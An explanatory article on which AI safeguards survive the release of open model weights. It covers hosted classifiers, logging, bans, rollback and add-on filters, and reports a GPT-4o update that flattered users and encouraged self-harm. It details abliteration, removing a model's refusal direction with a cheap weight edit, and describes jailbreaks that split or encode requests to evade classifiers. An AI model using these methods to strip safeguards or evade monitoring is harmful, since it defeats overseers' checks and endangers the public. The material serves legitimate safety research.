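# AI safety methods built for hosted models and what remains of them when weights are released

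## What an open-weight release is and where safeguards sit

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, are available for anyone to download. Examples include DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people use it by sending requests there. Developers of closed models usually protect them with training, filters on inputs and outputs, and enforcement of usage rules. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that none of these gives reliable assurance for a model whose weights are public. A protection that is unreliable against a determined person can still be useful.

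### Training, release and the API

A language model processes text as small pieces called tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token by multiplying and adding with a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights start out random. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode grammar, facts, computer code and whatever dangerous material the text contained.

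At that stage the model will continue a request for a poison recipe much as it continues a request for a cake recipe. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, including refusal training, which uses examples to teach the model to decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning is the general name for further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and anyone who has the weights can do it. The refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so the kind of training that added them can also remove them.

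In an API deployment, users don't receive the model's weights. Their programs send requests to the developer's servers through an interface, the API, and get answers back. Kimi K3 was released both through an API and as open weights within a few weeks. Moonshot, a Beijing company, launched it on 16 July 2026 through its website, apps and API, and promised the weights by 27 July in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026). The news site TechInformed reported that the weights later came out under a custom licence that lets third parties run the model on their own infrastructure. Until then, Moonshot could log every request, close an account or withdraw the model. After the weights came out, it could do these things only to its own customers.

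K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot trained it to run at roughly four bits per weight, so the files should total about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one hard disk. But Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, and few individuals own that many.

A release is also permanent, which Casper and colleagues illustrate by comparing two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluation found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenAI could stop offering the file but could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

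"Open-weight" implies less disclosure than "open-source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, asks AI developers for an account of the training data as well as the weights. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with that account. Fuller releases do exist. For example, a public consortium in Switzerland published the weights, data and training code of a national model. Someone who wants to remove a safeguard needs only the weights, but the extra information helps someone who wants to check one. Casper and colleagues note that developers often don't report how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to compare how well the filtering worked.

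People have good reasons to want the weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists several in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*: users can run a model privately without sending data to its maker, adapt it to their own task, and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. Some safety research also needs access to the weights. All of these benefits depend on the developer giving up control.

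### Five places a safeguard can sit

Casper and colleagues sort safeguards by the stage at which they are applied, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. That order suits a developer planning the work. To find out which safeguards survive a release, it is more useful to ask what must stay true for each one to work, which depends mostly on where it sits.

Filters, usage logs and account bans sit on the server. They work as long as every request passes through a machine whose operator wants them there. These safeguards can trigger often. When Moonshot ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, on an in-house coding benchmark, 10% of the tasks set off the model's "cyber guard". The safeguards are also separable from the model. In a joint test of hacking ability, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran closed US models with them disabled to measure the models' full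 capabilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it this way from the start. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues consider valuable, but the user can trivially switch them off.

Trained refusal is stored in the weights, so every copy of the model includes it. It lasts unless someone spends the resources needed to change the relevant weights. AISI says that someone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Casper and colleagues go further and say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make doing so onerous. A person can also leave the weights unchanged and look for a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model answers a request it would normally refuse. Closed models can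 be jailbroken too.

Limiting what a model knows is also a safeguard in the weights, but it belongs in a separate category because it fails differently from trained refusals. A model trained to refuse still contains the information it withholds. If the model never learned the information, a misuser has to find it and teach it to the model, so the safeguard depends on that being difficult. Moonshot did something similar in October 2026, when it reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Hacking is a hard case for this approach. Casper and colleagues report good results from filtering out whole scientific domains, such as knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but treat hacking as an open question because attacking and defending a computer system require much the same skills.

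A licence works only if someone can identify the user and is prepared to enforce the terms. Publishing the weights leaves those terms intact, but it removes the developer's easiest way of noticing a breach, which was to read its own logs.

The last place for safeguards is the sites where people download models. A site can refuse or remove an upload, which has some effect as long as most people get their copies from a few well-known sites whose operators are willing to act. Casper and colleagues accept that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible, though no reliable method stops people from using and sharing the copies they already have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing the origin of harmful models among those that still need to be built.

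Closed developers stack these safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring so that one layer catches what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this strategy as defence-in-depth. Releasing the weights removes the developer's control over every layer after training. The full stack can also fail. In tests cited by the same report, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

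### Four kinds of user

Whether a safeguard works also depends on who is using the model. In the simplest case, a person uses the model as released, and can do so without a connection to any server. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal, from a model small enough to run on their phone. Such users aren't trying to defeat safeguards, and a built-in safeguard protects them from bad answers as well as protecting other people from harm they might cause.

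A downstream developer is anyone who adapts, hosts or builds on a model that someone else released. A careless developer might fine-tune the model for a harmless purpose, such as answering customers' questions, without checking whether it still refuses harmful requests. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which even benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been relatively safe.

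Some companies run open-weight models for paying customers. Many people will use K3 through one of these hosts because of the hardware it needs. The host controls the server, so it can run filters, keep logs and ban accounts much as the original developer could. The release doesn't oblige it to do any of this unless the licence requires it.

Finally, some people set out to remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. The table gives the expected result for each kind of user and each place a safeguard can sit.

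| Where the safeguard sits | Uses the model as released | Careless downstream developer | Hosting company | Sets out to remove safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Absent unless the user installs it | Absent unless the developer adds it | Works if the host runs it | Switched off |
| Weights (trained refusal) | Works, jailbreaks aside | May weaken unnoticed | Works, jailbreaks aside | Removable, at a varying cost |
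| Model's knowledge | Works | Works unless the new data fills the gap | Works | Holds until someone teaches the missing material |
| Licence | Binds, with little checking | Binds, with little checking | Binds a firm that others can find and sue | Ignored |
| Distribution sites | Point to the original version | Can flag or remove a faulty version | Little effect | Slow the spread of altered copies |

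Almost nothing survives in the last column, but the other columns cover a great deal of ordinary use. A refusal that an expert could remove in an afternoon still stops a teenager who never tries to remove it. The columns are not independent, though, because removing a safeguard takes skill only once. The person who removes it can upload the altered model, and someone with no skill can then use that version "as released". A safeguard that fails against experts therefore still protects people who have no interest in an altered copy, but it works much less well against people who look for one. How much less depends on how easy such copies are to find, so distribution sites matter more than their modest powers suggest.

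### How far open models trail closed ones

All this matters because the best open-weight models were only a few months behind closed ones in late 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a broad index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag at release has not shrunk steadily over the years. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

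Other general estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months from data on how long a task a model can complete. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4–6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8–10 months on tests whose questions are private. This may be because developers of open models tune them more closely to the public tests, in which case the shorter figures understate the gap. All of these comparisons also leave out any stronger models that the closed laboratories have not released.

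For hacking, the most immediate misuse concern, AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. On the networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. CAISI (2026), the American institute, independently matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, one of those February models, and its overall ability to a model from December 2025.

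AISI cautioned that its figure did not predict whether open models would soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, provided some evidence that open models would. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it could build complete working attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes Mythos and competes with Z.ai, but a more neutral estimate is close to theirs. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood 6–7 months before. AISI and Barry used different tests, so the change from "4 to 7" months to "6 to 7" is not evidence that the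 gap has widened. K3.1 Pro's general lag of three months does not apply to hacking, because Moonshot deliberately held that ability down.

AISI calls the gap between closed and open-weight models a preparation time. If the gap stays near half a year, a hacking ability that a closed developer now guards with filters and account checks will be downloadable by the middle of 2027. Defenders who already have access to the closed model would have until then to find and patch the vulnerabilities it can exploit.

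## Safeguards that need the developer to run the model

Many plans for managing the risks of advanced AI assume that the developer runs the model. For models of medium risk, a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, relies on identity checks, restrictions on what passes through the API, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of that framework would still apply to released weights. They concluded that all of these measures need the developer to control the interface between the user and the model. Part of the team works at Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its GLM models, so this criticism does not come only from companies that keep their weights closed.

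### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a model that scores text. On a hosted service, an input classifier scores each request before the main model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer as the main model writes it. If a score passes a threshold, the server blocks the exchange. Users can try to word a request so that it scores low, but they can't bypass the classifier, because they can reach the model only through the server.

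*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's detailed measurements of one such system. The team started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry (permitted) and of how to purify restricted chemicals (forbidden). A language model without safety training then wrote sample requests and answers for each category. The team added variations by translating the samples, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the result. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and generates new samples. The output classifier estimates after every token whether the whole answer will turn out harmful, so the server can cut an answer off halfway.

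Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for a usable product.

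A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was practical. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's web summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. However, participants in a bounty programme eventually found one universal jailbreak.

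The 86% success rate against refusal training alone is the relevant number for a released model, because refusal training is the part of this defence that a published copy would contain. The number overstates the danger somewhat, because the researchers kept only attacks that worked on a model with no safety training, and the model they tested, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is old. In a sample of the human testers' prompts, most of the protection also came from the classifiers, which run on the server. Those prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training, 14% with refusal training, and 0.5% with both classifiers added.

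The 2026 successor deals with two weaknesses that further testing had exposed. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking pieces, or have the model answer in a code that looked innocent to a classifier scoring the answer by itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore scored each answer together with the request that led to it. This made the classifiers 50% more expensive to run, so the team put a much cheaper check in front of them, called a linear probe. While a model writes, it computes a long list of intermediate numbers, its internal activity, for every token. The probe turns that list into an estimated probability of harm:

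p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the internal activity at the current token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Since the model already computes a, the probe adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system decided those cases using a weighted average of the two scores.

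Anthropic says the new system adds roughly 1% to computing costs. In the trial, the system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. The older design flagged only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues recalibrated it for comparison, so most of the improvement on the earlier 0.38% does not come from the new architecture. There is less evidence on robustness than on computing cost and refusals. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At the older rate they would have found three or four, so the new system is probably harder to break, but one vulnerability is too few to be sure.

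None of this protection is included when a model's weights are released. The larger classifier is a separate model. A developer could publish a probe alongside an open model, and it would work because anyone who runs the model has access to its internal activity, but they could choose not to run the probe. Calibration is also easier for a host. Anthropic measured unwanted refusals on its own customers' conversations, which a developer who only publishes weights doesn't have.

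### Logs, identity checks and bans

These classifiers score one conversation at a time, while usage monitoring looks for patterns across many, such as an account that sends slightly different versions of a blocked request all night. Some of the people who attacked Anthropic's prototype split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, which an analyst with the logs might be able to piece together.

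Developers don't have such logs for models they have released, so Tse and colleagues suggest substitutes. A company can study abuse of comparable hosted models and assume that something similar is happening with downloaded ones. It can also inspect altered versions that people upload publicly, and exchange warnings with other companies. A company may learn from these methods that a kind of misuse exists, but it will rarely learn who is doing it.

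There is some evidence that offenders try to avoid hosted safeguards. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on his research, Casper cited the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child sexual abuse material online. The foundation found that people who generate such images prefer open models because they can run them offline on their own devices, with few if any opportunities for moderation or detection. This preference suggests that hosted safeguards have some effect.

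Identity checks, often called "know your customer" after the banking rules, tie an account to a real person or organisation. A developer can then reserve riskier abilities for people it has vetted and withdraw them later. With downloadable weights, the check can happen only once, before the download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers give the weights of the riskiest models only to credentialed researchers, much as UK Biobank does with health data. This is no longer open release in the usual sense, and it fails if a copy leaks from any recipient.

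An account ban depends on both of the previous safeguards, because without logs the developer doesn't know whom to ban, and without an identity check the banned person can open another account. When the same model is also available as a download, a user banned from the developer's API loses only the convenience of that API. That convenience matters more for larger models. Somebody banned from every service that runs Kimi K3 would need their own hardware, and Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a ban is no obstacle to using it.

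### Patches and rollback

A developer that holds the only copy of a model can repair it after deploying it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that its servers put in front of every conversation. This immediately reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

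Testing before launch had not stopped the update. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. It later suspected that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that limited flattery. OpenAI caught the problem by watching the model in use and fixed it by editing the model's instructions and then replacing the model, all on its own servers.

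OpenAI gave up those options when it released gpt-oss four months later, as its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges. If gpt-oss had had the same fault as the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and advised people to switch. But every company that had built on the original would have had to learn of the problem, test the replacement and install it. Tse and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees companies will do this, and that a flaw in a popular open model can spread to many products at once.

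A developer who finds a flaw after releasing a model's weights still has a little influence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads can slow the model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make the faulty model obsolete sooner. This should work reasonably well on businesses that want the best current model, but it will not work on someone who wants the old version because of its flaw.

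The GPT-4o case also illustrates a drawback of central control. The faulty update reached ChatGPT's users within two days, whether or not they wanted it. A clinic running a fixed copy of an open model would have kept the version it had tested, but it would also have missed any later repair until its staff installed it.

### One harmful request by two routes

Suppose someone asks a model how to purify a restricted chemical. The table compares what happens to the request in a hosted service with the safeguards described above and in a downloaded copy of an open model.

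| Stage | Hosted service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | The developer can ask for identification and turn the person away | The download site can do the same, but the person can get the file from someone else |
| Sending the request | An input classifier can block it | The request goes straight to the model |
| The model's own response | Refusal training may lead to a refusal | Refusal training may lead to a refusal, unless someone has removed it |
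| While the answer appears | A probe or an output classifier can cut it off | The answer continues unless the user has installed a filter |
| Afterwards | Staff can find the exchange in the logs and ban the account | Nobody else has a record |
| Trying again next month | The developer may have patched the weakness | Whatever worked before still works |

On a downloaded copy, the only dependable obstacle is the model's own refusal, and the user can attack it as often as they like. Each failed attempt uses a little electricity, but it doesn't leave a record or put an account at risk as it would on the hosted service. Direct access to the weights also makes it easier to find an attack that works, as a later section explains.

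Other people can intervene outside the AI system, wherever the model runs. A chemical supplier can refuse a suspicious order, and Tse and colleagues mention checks by companies that make DNA to order. These defences matter more when the model runs on a private machine.

### Filter models that anyone can install

Developers who release weights can also release a filter, and several have. Meta's Llama Guard 4 is a classifier with 12 billion weights. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, it labels text or images in a request or an answer as safe or unsafe, and lists the content categories that an unsafe item falls under.

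OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy together with the content to check, and gives a conclusion with its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. A gaming forum can write a policy on posts about cheating and revise it the next day without training anything. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for products that teenagers use. However, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that the model can be slow and costly to run, and that a classifier trained for one complex risk may do better. For its own products, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to pick out the content worth checking. Anthropic uses its probe to save compute in much the same way.

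Newer filters tend to be smaller. Qwen3Guard, which Qwen (2025) built on its own open models, assigns a risk level to both requests and answers. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes a text and image filter with 3 billion weights and reports that it outperforms models up to seven times its size. In October 2026 the company Musubi added PolicyLM, which has 1.7 billion weights. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) say in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* that it reads a policy and scores several categories in one pass, fast enough for live chat. At that size, cost gives a well-meaning developer little reason to leave a filter out.

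Whoever runs the software decides whether to use the filter. If a school builds a homework assistant on an open model and adds Llama Guard, the school can turn it off, but the pupils can't, because they reach the model through the school's server. For its users, the assistant therefore has a hosted safeguard, with the school in the developer's place. The UK AI Security Institute expects add-on filters to help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and to give downstream developers something to build on.

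Publishing a filter also has a drawback, because an attacker who expects a service to use Llama Guard can download it and practice evading it in private. Operators who add their own rules or combine several filters should be less vulnerable than those who install a well-known filter unchanged.

Platforms can also run a separate filter on the images people upload. A platform doesn't need to know which model produced an image, or whether that model had any safeguards. OpenAI (2026) published a model card in November for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, with guidance on building it into a child-safety system. For the offline image generation that Casper described, upload is one of the few points where a filter can still help. It can limit the spread of the images but can't prevent someone from making them.

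### Companies that host open models

A company that runs an open model for customers can rebuild nearly every safeguard in the hosted column of the table, including identity checks and replacing a faulty version. The gpt-oss model card says that some businesses will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's products. Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and usage monitoring to shift to distribution platforms and the companies that deploy the models. They describe this role in general terms and give no figures on how many hosts have taken it on.

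Any company with the hardware can host an open model, so a customer whose requests keep getting blocked can move to a more permissive host. Anthropic can set a minimum level of protection for Claude models because only it and the partners it chooses can serve them. A careful host of an open model protects its own customers and the people they might harm through its service, but it can't stop anyone from using the model elsewhere.

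Hosts still matter more for the largest models. Tse and colleagues argue that the computing power and skill needed to serve and fine-tune these models concentrate the risk among well-resourced actors. Most misuse of a model like K3 by ordinary people would therefore have to go through a company's server. If a few large hosts adopted the same filters and shared information about banned customers, they could cover much of that traffic. The same agreement would achieve very little for gpt-oss-20b, and cheaper hardware and smaller models of equal ability will steadily make it less effective for large models too.

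### Hosted safeguards fail as well

People often jailbreak closed models, so it is fair to ask how much losing these safeguards matters. Anthropic's bounty participants did not find a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of its new classifiers, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Tse and colleagues add that some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, which can override a model's safety training without anyone downloading the weights.

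A flaw can last longer in released software or models than on a developer's own servers. During the test of the 2025 prototype, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let the server send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A developer can fix an error like that for every user by correcting it once on its own servers. If thousands of people had installed the filter software themselves, the same error would persist in every copy that nobody updated. A weakness in a released model's refusals likewise remains for as long as copies of that model exist.

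Getting past a hosted filter can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of the attacks that disguise both the request and the answer on a test of graduate-level science. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% when asked normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less, as the researchers warn. Someone running a downloaded model doesn't need a disguise because there is no filter to get past.

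A developer can patch a flaw only after learning about it, and an attacker who has found a good jailbreak has a strong reason to keep it secret. Patches can also take a long time, as with the redesign that addressed split and coded requests, which appeared about a year after the original system. A patch can't take back an answer that someone has already saved. Even a perfect patch keeps a dangerous ability out of reach only until an open model has the same ability.

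## Refusal as a removable direction inside the model

On a downloaded copy, the model's own refusal is often the only safeguard against harmful answers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found a single direction in the internal activity that they could erase to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. People now call this kind of edit abliteration.

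### How a direction can carry refusal

A model processes each token in steps called layers, which build up its internal activity, the list of numbers that Anthropic's probe reads. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The final version determines which token is likely to come next. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the list has 1,536 numbers in a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights and 5,120 in the version with 14 billion.

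A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper. A list of 5,120 numbers marks a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions, where the same geometry applies, and a direction is an arrow in that space. To find the refusal direction, researchers give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the internal activity at the same point in each, and average each set. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

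r = (average activity on harmful requests) − (average activity on harmless requests)

Averaging cancels out most of what is particular to one request, such as its topic. It leaves what the harmful requests have in common, which includes whatever leads the model to refuse them. The researchers then shrink or stretch r to length 1 and call the result r̂. Removing the refusal component from an activity list a means measuring how far a extends along r̂ and subtracting that amount:

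a′ = a − (r̂ · a) r̂

Suppose a model's activity consisted of only two numbers, and four requests produced the values in the table below. The two harmful requests average (3, 4) and the two harmless ones average (0, 0), so r is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). For the poison request, r̂ · a is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. Subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) from (7, 1) leaves (4, −3).

| Request | Activity | Amount along r̂ | After removal |
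|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a poison | (7, 1) | 5 | (4, −3) |
| How soap works | (4, −3) | 0 | (4, −3) |
| How to break into a bank's computers | (−1, 7) | 5 | (−4, 3) |
| How to back up a laptop | (−4, 3) | 0 | (−4, 3) |

The removal erases the refusal signal but keeps the topic, so later layers receive the poison request as an ordinary chemistry question and the break-in as an ordinary computing question. In a real model, thousands of other numbers still differ between a request about poison and one about soap, so the model answers the question the user asked. Harmless requests in a real model also have a small component along r̂, so removing it changes them slightly.

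Arditi and colleagues also tested the reverse by adding the direction to the models' activity on harmless requests, and the models refused those too. This is good evidence that the direction causes refusal and doesn't merely accompany it.

Someone with white-box access, meaning the ability to see and compute with a model's weights, can make the removal permanent. Each layer adds to the list by multiplying with blocks of weights. Replacing each block W with (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)W, where I is the matrix that changes nothing, prevents the layer from adding anything along r̂. The result is an ordinary model file that anyone can copy and run.

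### What the edit changes and what it leaves

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, measured the effect of removing the refusal direction from three small models, using 550 harmful questions. Llama-2-7B-chat refused all of them before the edit and 20.7% afterwards. Two Qwen 2.5 models each refused about 93% before the edit, and 15.1% and 13.6% afterwards. All three still wrote coherent answers and lost between 0.7 and 1.6 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

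Those models are old, but the method still works on large recent ones. Anthropic's altered copy of GLM-5.3 scored 3%, 2% and 12% on three refusal tests where the original scored about 90%, as Webb Wright of Gizmodo reported in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* (2026).

Removing the refusal direction does little other damage to a model, but Arditi and colleagues found one clear exception on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Wollschläger and colleagues measured losses of 3.0 to 8.3 points on it across seven models. They then searched for a refusal direction with fewer side effects instead of taking the difference between averages, which cut the losses by about 40%. So a good part of the damage came from the crude way of finding the direction, and attackers can expect less damage as methods improve.

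The edit needs no retraining and no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues estimate that it costs under $5 for a model with 70 billion weights. The cost is this low because the answers are already in the weights, so the model doesn't have to learn anything new.

Abliteration therefore can't supply knowledge the model lacks. On 11 November, a week after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chris Stokel-Walker reported that someone was already advertising an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026). Removing the refusals wouldn't give the model any hacking ability that Moonshot had managed to keep out of it.

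The edited model may still recognise that a request is harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal but left recognition in place. Abu Shairah and colleagues' measurements fit this. In their three standard models, the distance between the average activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones was still 62–74% of what it had been before the edit. A company hosting an altered model could therefore probably still train a probe to catch harmful requests, but a person running it privately has no reason to.

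### One direction or several

The strict claim that refusal depends on a single direction has not held up. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions that met three conditions: erasing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and erasing it leaves ordinary answers unchanged. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that could be mixed in any positive amounts to give another working refusal direction. These mixtures form a cone containing infinitely many refusal directions.

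Many directions could still reflect one mechanism. Two perpendicular directions can affect each other because later layers mix them, and when the team erased one, the other often weakened in those layers. They therefore searched for directions that stayed equally strong when they erased the others, and found several. Each new direction tended to remove fewer refusals than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, erasing at least four of them together worked better than erasing the difference between averages, which would be hard to explain if they all belonged to one mechanism.

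Two papers from 2026 narrow the disagreement. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague. Each kind has its own direction, and the directions for safety and content policy are closest together. But pushing the model along any of these directions produced much the same tradeoff between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. The paper proposes that all the kinds share a core, while features specific to each category shape the style of the refusal. Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one direction is enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and that several different directions work about equally well. For refusals in general contexts,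 even five directions together were not enough.

A single direction can control the refusals that come from safety training, which are the ones that matter most for an open release. The extra directions don't seem to help the defender much. In these experiments, erasing one direction was often enough to remove refusals, whereas if the model had several mechanisms that backed each other up, the others would have kept working. An attacker who knew about more of the directions could remove refusals more reliably.

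### Training refusals that are harder to isolate

Abu Shairah and colleagues suspect that refusal is easy to isolate because refusals are so uniform. Llama 2 opens its refusals with nearly the same words whether the request is about phishing or shoplifting, so one concentrated signal can produce them all. As a defence, they made refusals more varied by fine-tuning the three models on 4,289 harmful requests, each paired with a longer refusal that gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines to help and explains why. They added 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers to keep the models useful. The table shows how many of the 550 harmful questions each version refused.

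| Model | Original | Original after the edit | With longer refusals | With longer refusals, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 96.7% |

The edit also did more damage to two of the defended models. Llama lost 4.6 points on MMLU and the smaller Qwen lost 5.2, although the larger Qwen lost only half a point. This suggests that the training had tied refusal more closely to those two models' other abilities.

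The refusal figures may somewhat overstate how well the defence works. Another language model judged whether each answer was safe, and it might well have counted garbled answers as safe. About 11% of the defended Llama model's answers were incoherent after the edit. A bigger problem is that the team tested the defence only against the attack it was designed for, which removes one direction found by averaging.

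*INSEP* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, makes the same criticism. It also describes an attack that breaks Representation Rerouting, an older defence that had survived the removal of a single standard direction. Passing the standard test is therefore weak evidence that a defence will withstand a different attack.

The two groups disagree about whether a defended model should keep harmful and harmless requests separate internally. In Abu Shairah and colleagues' defended models, activity on the two kinds of request kept more of its original separation after the edit than in the standard models. They think the defence works because this separation lets the model still tell the requests apart. *INSEP* treats the separation as a weakness, because an attacker needs it to estimate the direction. Its method trains the model so that activity on the two kinds of request overlaps along the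 line between their averages, while the model keeps refusing the harmful ones. The *INSEP* argument seems stronger against an attacker who works from averages, but it is less clear that the method would stop someone who searches for a direction by its effect on the model's answers, as Wollschläger and colleagues did.

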